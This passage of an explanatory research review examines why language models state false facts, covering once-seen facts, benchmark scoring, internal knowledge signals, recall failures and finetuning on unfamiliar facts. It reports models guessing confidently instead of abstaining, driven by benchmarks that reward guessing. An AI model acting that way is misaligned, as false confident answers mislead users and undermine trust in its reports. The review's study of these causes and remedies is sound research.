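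The number of once-seen facts indicates how many other facts the training text has missed. A model may still correctly remember a fact it saw once, such as a birthday from a single obituary. Capitals of countries appear many times, so s is near zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

Experiments with controlled training data support the link. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of facts that appeared only once in training and found that the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with that share, starting from about zero. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, halved the rate in some cases by making the models less well calibrated. The theory predicts this, since only a miscalibrated model can fall below the floor.

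#### Why next-word prediction is not essential

The proof uses only the probability of a complete text, so its result holds whether a model produces that text one word at a time, all at once or backwards. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time, and they conclude that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language rather than from generating text word by word.

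Teacher forcing plays a different role in this account than in the theory of exposure bias. It pushes a model towards calibration, and a calibrated model states dates where the training text states dates. The source of the prefixes does not matter, because a model trained on prefixes it had written itself, with the same facts as before, would still have no information about Lindqvist's birthday.

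The floor rests on strong assumptions: the facts follow no pattern, each can be written in only one way, and users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Real users may ask about celebrities far more or far less often than that. The floor also doesn't explain why models invent references, an error for which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge they are notorious. References to books and articles usually appear in many places, because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does. If so, some false answers concern facts that appeared repeatedly in the training text.

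### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A missing fact explains why a model can't give the right answer, but not why it gives a false one instead of "I don't know". Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues blame the false statements that remain on the way developers test the models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a false answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

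Deducting points for false answers changes when a model should guess. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a false answer loses L points, and abstaining earns zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns an average of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

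The SimpleQA results show how much we can miss by looking only at accuracy. They include two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a second run in which the question text included a statement that only correct answers earn credit and an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
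| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When neither model has instructions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many false answers. When GPT-5-mini is told to guess, its accuracy rises by 5.8 points and its rate of false answers by 55.9 points, although its weights and knowledge are the same in both runs. Most of the difference in false answers between the two models therefore came from how readily they guessed, not from what they knew.

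The same incentive discourages a simple safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. False answers fell from about 44% to about 14%, but correct ones also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a ranking by accuracy would favour the version without the safeguard. They showed that the incentive exists, but they did not train one model under two grading schemes, so it is still unclear how much of the guessing in released models it has caused. Incentives are also not the whole explanation. Even when models were told in the question that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit, equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for a false answer, all four leading models without the safeguard would have scored higher by never answering.

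#### How far models differ in guessing

The SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues also show how often models guess instead of abstaining. Of the questions that o4-mini failed to answer correctly, it gave a false answer to 97% and abstained on the rest. The share of false answers was 25% for GPT-5-mini, or 98% when it was told to guess. Among the four leading models, the share ranged from about half for Claude Opus 4.5 to nearly all for Gemini 3 Pro.

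These figures don't show that GPT-5-mini has learned more facts than o4-mini. Suppose two models each lack the answers to 40 out of 100 questions. A model that gives false answers to 97% of those 40 would make about 39 errors, while one that does so for 25% would make ten. So the two models may well lack answers for the same reason, such as facts missing from their training text, and differ only in how often they give a false answer instead of none.

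The gap does count against the view that pretraining alone determines the rate of false answers. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, all of these models learned to predict the next token given prefixes from the training text. If this shared training made false answers unavoidable, one model could hardly give them about four times as often as another. The difference more likely comes from later training.

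### How a model registers that it knows something

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of whether it can answer correctly. Researchers have looked for this signal in the values a network computes as it processes a question. The network passes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read or alter the values at any layer.

There is good evidence that such signals exist. In a small model, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a graded signal that separates invented names from real ones, and obscure real names from common ones. The output of a single attention head, one of the network's many small components, was enough to separate obscure names from common ones with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the direction in the network's values that reveals an invention differs from the one that controls it, so detecting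 the problem didn't give a way to prevent it.

The signal also appears to be separate from the facts. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models whether they could answer a question correctly. The researchers scrambled the subject's name, then restored the original values one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the original yes or no. The layers that mattered most were about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier research had located the facts at about one-third.

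If a model's answers and its yes-or-no judgements are separate, one can change without the other. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, and all seven then answered more questions correctly, but in six the yes-or-no judgement became a worse predictor of whether the answer would be right. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its judgement score fell from 0.739 to 0.519 on the same scale, barely better than chance.

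Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the scores a model gave to the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of a refusal, such as "Unsure", before it had written anything. Across ten models and three sets of questions, the higher-scoring option matched whether the model then answered or refused 97.6% of the time. The scores usually favoured answering less when a question had no answer, so the models did distinguish these questions from answerable ones. But the answer token still scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Components in earlier layers pushed the scores towards answering, and later components that favoured abstaining were often too weak to reverse this.

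The preference that leads to the unsupported answer is already present when the only prefix is the user's question, which is the most useful part of this result for the dispute over exposure bias. The evidence is less direct for facts missing from training, because the unanswerable questions included ones that nobody can answer and ones about a passage from which the answer had been removed. The ten models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion weights.

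### Facts that the model stores but cannot recall

A model may also hold a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Yu and colleagues (2024) traced some false answers to lower layers with too little information about the subject, and others to upper layers that failed to pick out the right attribute.

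Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the two kinds of failure from models' answers to different questions about the same fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They asked 13 models each question eight times, with and without thinking, collecting more than four million answers. A question counts as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were correct.

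One fact tested is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether the model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text up to just before Paterson's name and had it continue. In a second test, they followed the same text with a direct question about the bassist's name. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either test without thinking.

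The knowledge test has four questions, which the model answers without seeing the text. Two direct questions, worded differently, are about who the bassist was, and two reverse questions are about which band Paterson formed with the three others. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four correctly. The table gives the results for six of the models as shares of all facts.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled even with thinking | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, recalled directly |
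|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The strongest models of the time had encoded 95–98% of the facts, and the newer GPT-5.2 had encoded 92%. Yet the facts that these models had encoded but failed to recall without thinking ranged from 25.8% of the whole set for Gemini 3 Pro to 33.7% for GPT-5. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, now limits the accuracy of such models.

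They also argue that making a model larger mainly improves encoding. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while the share encoded but not recalled rose. But the second share could rise only because the larger models had encoded more facts. Recall also improved with size when measured only on the facts each model had encoded. The smallest Gemma directly recalled about 6% of them, and the largest about 47%.

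#### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall failed most often for obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded almost as large a share of the facts from the obscure pages (94.5%) as from the popular ones (99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the obscure pages, against 84.6% from the popular ones. Earlier researchers had mostly taken poor results on rare facts as a sign that the model had never stored them.

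Recall also depended on the direction of the question. In 2024 Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when the question starts from B. GPT-5 showed a mild form of it, answering both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%.

A common explanation is that the model learns the link in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. If the model had no link from Paterson to the band, it should struggle to recognise the band's name in a list. But in this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. They take this as evidence that the models have the link but can't use it to produce the name.

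Multiple choice is a weak test of that, because a model can also succeed by eliminating wrong options. The Paterson question, for example, is about a band formed by former members of Friends Again, which rules out Friends Again as an answer even though it is one of the options. The result still shows that reverse questions are hard mainly when the model has to produce the answer itself.

#### What thinking recovers

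With thinking switched on, models trained to use it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. It might make answers more varied, so that a correct one appears by luck more often. It might let the model deduce the fact from other facts. It might also bring related material into the prefix that makes the stored fact easier to retrieve, as people sometimes remember a name by thinking about where they heard it. Calderon and colleagues reject luck for the models trained to think, because those models also became more consistent. They find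 deduction harder to exclude, but favour retrieval because questions such as where Oasis played their first show need no chain of reasoning.

The result weakens the case for a strong version of the exposure bias theory. A model that thinks answers from a long prefix of its own text, yet it makes fewer factual errors than when it answers from the user's question alone, so self-written text can evidently help. However, these models' training in thinking included practice on their own text, and reinforcement learning may itself improve recall. The Gemma models had no such training. When Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step, the models became more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight, but less likely to be right consistently.

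### How much depends on the definitions

The gap between encoding and knowledge comes partly from how WikiProfile defines them. A model needs to pass only one of two tests for encoding, but all four for knowledge. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the Wikipedia text, and the results were independent. It would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time and all four 66% of the time. These figures are close to those for the strongest models, even though the hypothetical model has no special difficulty with recall.

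Real results are not independent, since a model that fails one question about Paterson is more likely to fail the next. The calculation is therefore a reason to be cautious about the size of the gap, but it doesn't explain the gap. The definitions can't have produced the differences between rare and popular facts, or between answers with and without thinking, because each comparison applies the same test to both sides.

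GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of the facts it had encoded under the full definition, which requires it to answer in both directions. The figure would be 82.9% if the two direct questions were enough. About half of its recall failures are therefore facts it could state in the same direction as Wikipedia. Failing in the other direction seldom matters to a user who, for example, asks for a chemist's birthday and doesn't need the model to name the chemist from the date.

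The encoding test may also be too easy to pass. The model sees at least 30 words of the original article, which might let it infer a name that it couldn't otherwise produce. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose names that nobody could guess from the text, and they excluded thinking to make deduction harder. They also repeated the analysis with stricter pass marks, requiring up to 99% of answers to be correct, and encoding stayed nearly complete in the strongest models.

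The choice of facts limits the conclusion most. All of them come from the opening paragraphs of articles on Wikipedia, which developers value as training text. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded so that they could test small models too. The finding that a model has encoded 98% of these facts is therefore weak evidence about whether it has encoded facts from obituaries or the minutes of town meetings, which are Kalai and colleagues' examples of details that may appear only once.

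A model can recall a fact and still get a question that depends on it wrong. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a question might ask for a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. Across 2,925 such questions, eight combinations of model and thinking setting chose the wrong person between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model had answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that a stronger association from training, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, can outweigh the information in the question.

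### What each explanation predicts for obscure facts

Missing facts and failed recall would both cause more errors about obscure people than about famous ones, so we can't tell which is responsible from a higher error rate alone. A better prompt may be enough if the model has stored Lindqvist's birthday but fails to recall it, whereas only new information can supply the date if it was never in the training text.

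| Test | The date was missing from training | The model stored the date but can't recall it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the start of an article about Lindqvist, without the date | Still guesses | Often completes it correctly |
| Offer four dates to choose from | Right about a quarter of the time | Right more often than that |
| Let the model think before it answers | Little or no improvement | Often recovers the date |
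| Train a larger model on the same text | No improvement | May improve |

In WikiProfile, results for rare facts mostly fit the right-hand column, at least for the strongest models. Small models are different. Gemma 3 1B couldn't complete most of the articles even when given the original text. But those articles were on Wikipedia and very probably in its training data, so the model may have seen the facts without storing them. Neither a count of once-seen facts nor a test of recall describes this third possibility well.

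The two explanations conflict over errors about facts that the training text repeats, such as invented references to published articles. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to a network that represents titles poorly. WikiProfile suggests a more hopeful explanation, that the model has stored the title but fails to retrieve it when asked. Giving the model the text around a citation of the article would help to show which explanation is right.

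For facts that appear in one obscure document or in none, the argument from missing data is much stronger, and no improvement in recall would remove those errors. The share of everyday errors that come from missing facts rather than failed recall depends on what people ask. That share can't be estimated from WikiProfile, because its facts were chosen for being well documented, or from the once-seen floor, which is based on the assumption that people ask about things as often as the training text mentions them.

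## The view that finetuning on unfamiliar facts causes errors

Some example answers used in supervised finetuning contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. According to the third explanation of factual errors, training on such answers teaches the model to state facts it hasn't learned. Experiments since 2024 suggest that this training can also make the model lose facts it had already learned.

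### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, presented the best-known version of the argument in a public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. The lecture is online as Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

As the technology news site The Decoder reported, Schulman compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph whose links connect things such as *Star Wars* and science fiction. Finetuning teaches the model to turn this graph into answers. Suppose that one example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the link is already in the graph, the model learns to output what the graph contains. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which is *Solo*. If that link is missing, the example teaches the model to produce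 an answer anyway.

The example answer about *Solo* is correct, so checking the training data for mistakes would not prevent the problem. To prevent it, a developer would have to know which facts the model has already learned, and the people who write example answers usually don't know that. Schulman predicted that the problem would be worse for small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, a popular method at the time, because a small model has learned fewer facts than the model it copies.

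Leo Gao made a similar argument in 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Gao considered giving the model everything the human writer knows, but thought this impractical because people leave so much unstated. When something is missing, the model guesses without warning. Training also does harm when the model knows more than the writer, because the model learns to ignore what it knows.

Schulman thought false statements had other causes too. He distinguished wrong guesses from a tendency to complete patterns, which included continuing a mistake made earlier in the same text. He proposed adding example answers that express uncertainty or question a false premise, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to give them.

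### How this differs from exposure bias

In both explanations, teacher-forced training causes the errors. Exposure bias is the mismatch between human-written prefixes in training and model-written prefixes in use, whereas Schulman attributes the errors to the token that training rewards after a human-written prefix.

Suppose a finetuning example asks when Karin Lindqvist, an obscure chemist, was born and answers "1931", which the example's writer looked up. Later a user asks when another obscure chemist was born. The mismatch is that the writer had a source for the date and the model has none. The model has the same kind of prefix in both cases, since it has to produce the year after a question that somebody else wrote.

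The two explanations therefore call for different remedies. If exposure bias causes the errors, the model needs practice continuing its own text, whereas if unfamiliar answers cause them, developers can keep the same prefixes and change or remove the answers. Training on the model's own outputs may do both, because text the model writes is less likely to introduce facts it doesn't know. An improvement from such training therefore doesn't by itself show which problem caused the errors.

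### What a model answers when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what finetuned models do with questions they can't answer. They began with what a model can learn from an unfamiliar example. It may be unable to connect the question with the answer, but it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers tend to follow unfamiliar questions. They call the best such strategy a "blind guess":

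P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the answer in example i, and L is the training loss. P must be the same for every question. With the usual loss, P_unf gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a finetuned model would fall back on this distribution whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

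"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" tested this by finetuning Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one training set, the answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Giving B and C equal probability on these unfamiliar questions has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while giving all four letters equal probability has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. The models trained on the two sets both favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C, whichever letter was correct.

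They then trained three models on short quiz questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to each unfamiliar question, and it gave that answer more often when tested on unfamiliar questions. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, spread at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions. It answered "I don't know" about equally often on both, so the placement of those answers in training mattered as well as their number.

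This is direct evidence for Schulman's argument. Exposure bias can't explain the differences, because all three models were trained with teacher forcing and only the example answers differed.

Training a model on its own text doesn't remove the problem either. Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −3 for a false one and, in one version, −3 for abstaining. A random guess among four options then averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, the model learned to abstain. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in benchmarks.

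Kang and colleagues showed that finetuning controls how a model responds when it lacks a fact. Models that have only been pretrained also invent dates, however, so the result does not show that guessing begins with finetuning. Removing unfamiliar examples from the finetuning data might therefore do little to stop the guessing, because the remaining answers would not show the model how to abstain.

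### Losing facts the model once knew

Most later experiments build on *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The paper measured a different kind of harm by testing whether learning new facts in finetuning makes a model worse at questions it could already answer.

The researchers first had to find out what the model knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, and based their questions on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four other questions and answers as examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They then used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

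| Category | The model's answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

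The last category was a good test of which facts the model did not know, since the model answered at most 3.2% of unknown test questions correctly after finetuning, whichever category it was trained on.

Gekhman and colleagues then built finetuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested each model on separate questions whose answers were not in its finetuning examples. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the highest accuracy on validation questions, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. With training stopped at that point, removing the unknown examples from the finetuning set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones had clearly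 lowered test accuracy, in proportion to their share of the data.

A linear formula described the results well, accounting for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Suppose half of the examples are known and half unknown. The formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too.

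Accuracy fell much more in a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on highly known facts dropped from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Training on unknown facts also caused errors on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could lower accuracy on who founded an organisation. The estimated effect of unknown examples on these questions was about a third as large as on the kinds of question used in training.

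Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman argued. But their main test couldn't measure that habit directly, because the model answered every question whether it knew the answer or not. Accuracy could fall only if the model got questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Another of their experiments gives a better idea of how much the habit matters. They took a training set in which half of the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". They reported the share of test questions that each model answered and its accuracy on those, which gives these shares of all test questions:

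| Answers given for unknown examples | Training | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

When the training answers were true, training for longer raised the rate of false answers by about 4 points. Changing the answers to "I don't know" lowered that rate by about 35 points at the best stopping point, but also lowered the rate of correct answers by about 7 points. In this experiment, always answering accounted for many more false answers than the loss of known facts did.

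The practical advice was to stop training early, filter out unknown examples, or relabel them. Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers took such findings into account and kept finetuning examples consistent with what the models had learned in pretraining.

### Three explanations for the loss

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to find out why models lose known facts. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as which country a place is in. They then tested it on highly known facts they had left out of the training set.

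Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. A version trained only on known facts remained stable and ended at 96%, so the fall was due to the new facts rather than to finetuning itself. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

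Training only on known facts can still damage some of what a model knows. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradual Learning* that models trained only on maybe-known facts lost some highly known ones. About 9% of Qwen2-7B's highly known facts fell to the two lowest categories, as did about 1% of LLaMA3-8B's, although some of this was random variation between tests. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on highly known facts reduced accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to 5% or less. They suggest that this training reinforced a way of retrieving facts that works only for well-stored ones.

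#### Keeping the facts with self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues could prevent most of the loss with self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then continued training on all the facts with an extra term in the loss:

loss = ordinary next-token loss + λ × KL(copy's predictions ‖ model's predictions)

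The KL term is the divergence used earlier to compare two distributions, and λ, which was set to 1, controls its strength. The model could still learn a new fact, but the KL term penalized changes to its other predictions. Accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many of the new facts as before. Penalizing changes to the model's weights worked much less well, leaving accuracy between 78% and 84%.

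Both terms use prefixes from the training examples, so the model never trains on prefixes it wrote itself. Kaplan and colleagues therefore removed most of these errors without changing exposure bias, the mismatch between true and self-written prefixes.

#### Testing the explanations with invented places

They considered three reasons why learning new facts might damage old ones:

- Copied answering behaviour: the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, as Schulman argued. Any set of unknown facts should then do similar harm.
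- Limited capacity: new facts take up room in the weights and push out old ones. Harm should then grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
- Interference: the model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing its answer for one name changes its answers for others like it. Only new facts about similar names should then do much harm.

To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented places, each paired with a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points with random identifiers, even when there were a million of them.

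They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with tokens from random identifiers. The similarity in the table compares the model's internal representations, before finetuning, of the invented names and of real cities. A similarity of 1 means that the representations point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
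|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rose steadily with similarity, as the interference explanation predicts. Limited capacity can't explain why a million random identifiers did so little damage. Copied answering behaviour doesn't easily explain it either, because both kinds of name gave the model equal practice at answering questions about unknown places.

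Interference is therefore the remaining explanation, but only for the loss of known facts. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure whether the models abstained on questions they couldn't answer, which is where Schulman's argument applies most directly. A model may also treat random identifiers as a special case and learn to guess about them without guessing more about real places. The results of Kaplan and colleagues are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues, since finetuning could both teach a model to guess and make it forget facts it knew.

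#### How one fact can disturb another

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a simple memory. It represents each place x as a list of numbers kₓ, called its key, and gives each possible answer y a score, u_yᵀWkₓ. W stands for the stored facts and u_y for the direction in the model's output that favours y. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes W, and this also changes the scores for Milan:

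change in y's score for Milan = η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how much two directions overlap. If the two keys don't overlap, the last factor is zero and the prediction for Milan doesn't change. If they overlap strongly, Greece's score rises relative to Italy's. The model forgets the fact when the wrong answer's score exceeds the right one's, so facts it predicted with less confidence are at greater risk. In the experiments, accuracy did fall more on maybe-known facts, from about 64% to 43%.

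This account gets the order of the results right but not their size. It predicts that forgetting depends on the sum of the squared overlaps across all the new facts. A million random identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 have a sum of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places have a sum of at most 10,000, because no overlap is larger than 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused less. Perhaps part of the measured similarity is common to all names and does no harm. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative, and the experiments support interference whether or not this formula is right.

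### Less attention to names

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied whether finetuning on unfamiliar facts damages the model's attention to earlier tokens. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught 2,000 of the biographies to Qwen2.5-1.5B by further pretraining, then used half of these as known facts in finetuning and kept the other half for testing. They used the remaining 1,000 biographies as the unknown facts.

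When all the birth years in the finetuning data were unknown and the other facts known, accuracy on the test people's birth years was 25%, compared with 55% after finetuning on known facts only. Results were similar for the other three kinds of fact. Errors on the kinds of fact that remained known increased only slightly. A small number of unknown examples severely reduced accuracy if the model saw no known examples of the same kind, but reduced it much less if it did. The harm therefore doesn't depend only on the overall share of unknown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues varied.

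Models that had learned more unknown facts also gave less attention to the person's name when they began to answer. Dang and colleagues suggest that these models relied too much on the surrounding words. The way errors spread supports this. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy by 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

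Whether weaker attention causes the errors is less certain. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the attention layers' outputs, the models made fewer errors on the affected kind of fact and on real questions from Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to names fell further even though accuracy improved, so lower attention can't be the whole cause.

Their most useful result is that the order of training matters. They trained models on unknown facts first and then on a smaller number of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy was clearly lower when they trained on the same mixture in random order. The known facts did not include the test facts, and they helped even with kinds of fact that they didn't cover. The model can't have relearned the test facts from this training,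 so many of the test facts must still have been in its weights. Much of the damage was therefore to recall, the weakness that Calderon and colleagues measured.

### How much this explains in practice

The experiments that measure lost knowledge use a narrow definition of error. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question correctly before finetuning. If the model never learned Lindqvist's birth year, its false answer of 1934 doesn't count, even though users may see such errors more often than the ones that do count.

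The training data in these experiments are also unusual, since developers seldom finetune a chatbot on thousands of bare facts, half of which are new to it. Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts first rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, as the model got better at answering questions, and then fell by 7.4 points to 79.5%. That fall was half the size of the one in the controlled experiment, and it left the model only 2.6 points below its starting level, a difference of six questions out of 229. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2%, above its starting level.

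Most of the models tested were small. Kaplan and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and their method has not been tested on models the size of leading chatbots. The harm doesn't clearly disappear with size, though. Dang and colleagues ran their main test on Qwen2.5-32B, which lost 74% of its accuracy on one kind of fact after a single pass through data where the facts of that kind were wholly unknown to it. Fewer facts in ordinary finetuning data should be unfamiliar to a larger model, but those that are may still do damage.

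All of these tests used questions with short answers or brief chains of reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues note that filtering out unknown facts is harder for long answers, where one example may mix many familiar and unfamiliar claims. In a biography of Lindqvist, the model might know the university but not the medal, and an example that states both would train it to state both a university and a medal for the next chemist.

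## Does generated text get worse as it grows longer?

If teacher forcing makes errors compound, a model should write worse text after a long stretch of its own writing than after an equally long stretch of human writing. In tests on small models, He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, found almost no difference, while Arora and colleagues found that errors grew faster than the text did. The two groups had their models pick tokens in different ways and defined errors differently, which explains much of the disagreement, and neither group checked whether the text was true.

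### Switching the prefix

He and colleagues trained a 16-layer network called Transformer-XL on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it the first 20 words of an article that was not in its training data, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 words. The prefix was either the article's real continuation or text the model had written. The model then wrote 20 more words, sampling each from its predicted probabilities. If continuing from its own text makes the model write worse, it should write better after real prefixes, and the difference should grow as the prefixes get longer.

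They measured this advantage with two ratios. The quality ratio compares the finished text:

quality ratio = S(text written after real prefixes) / S(text written after self-written prefixes)

S is a score such as BLEU, which measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts, here 10,000 real Wikipedia passages. The prediction ratio compares the model's probabilities for the next word:

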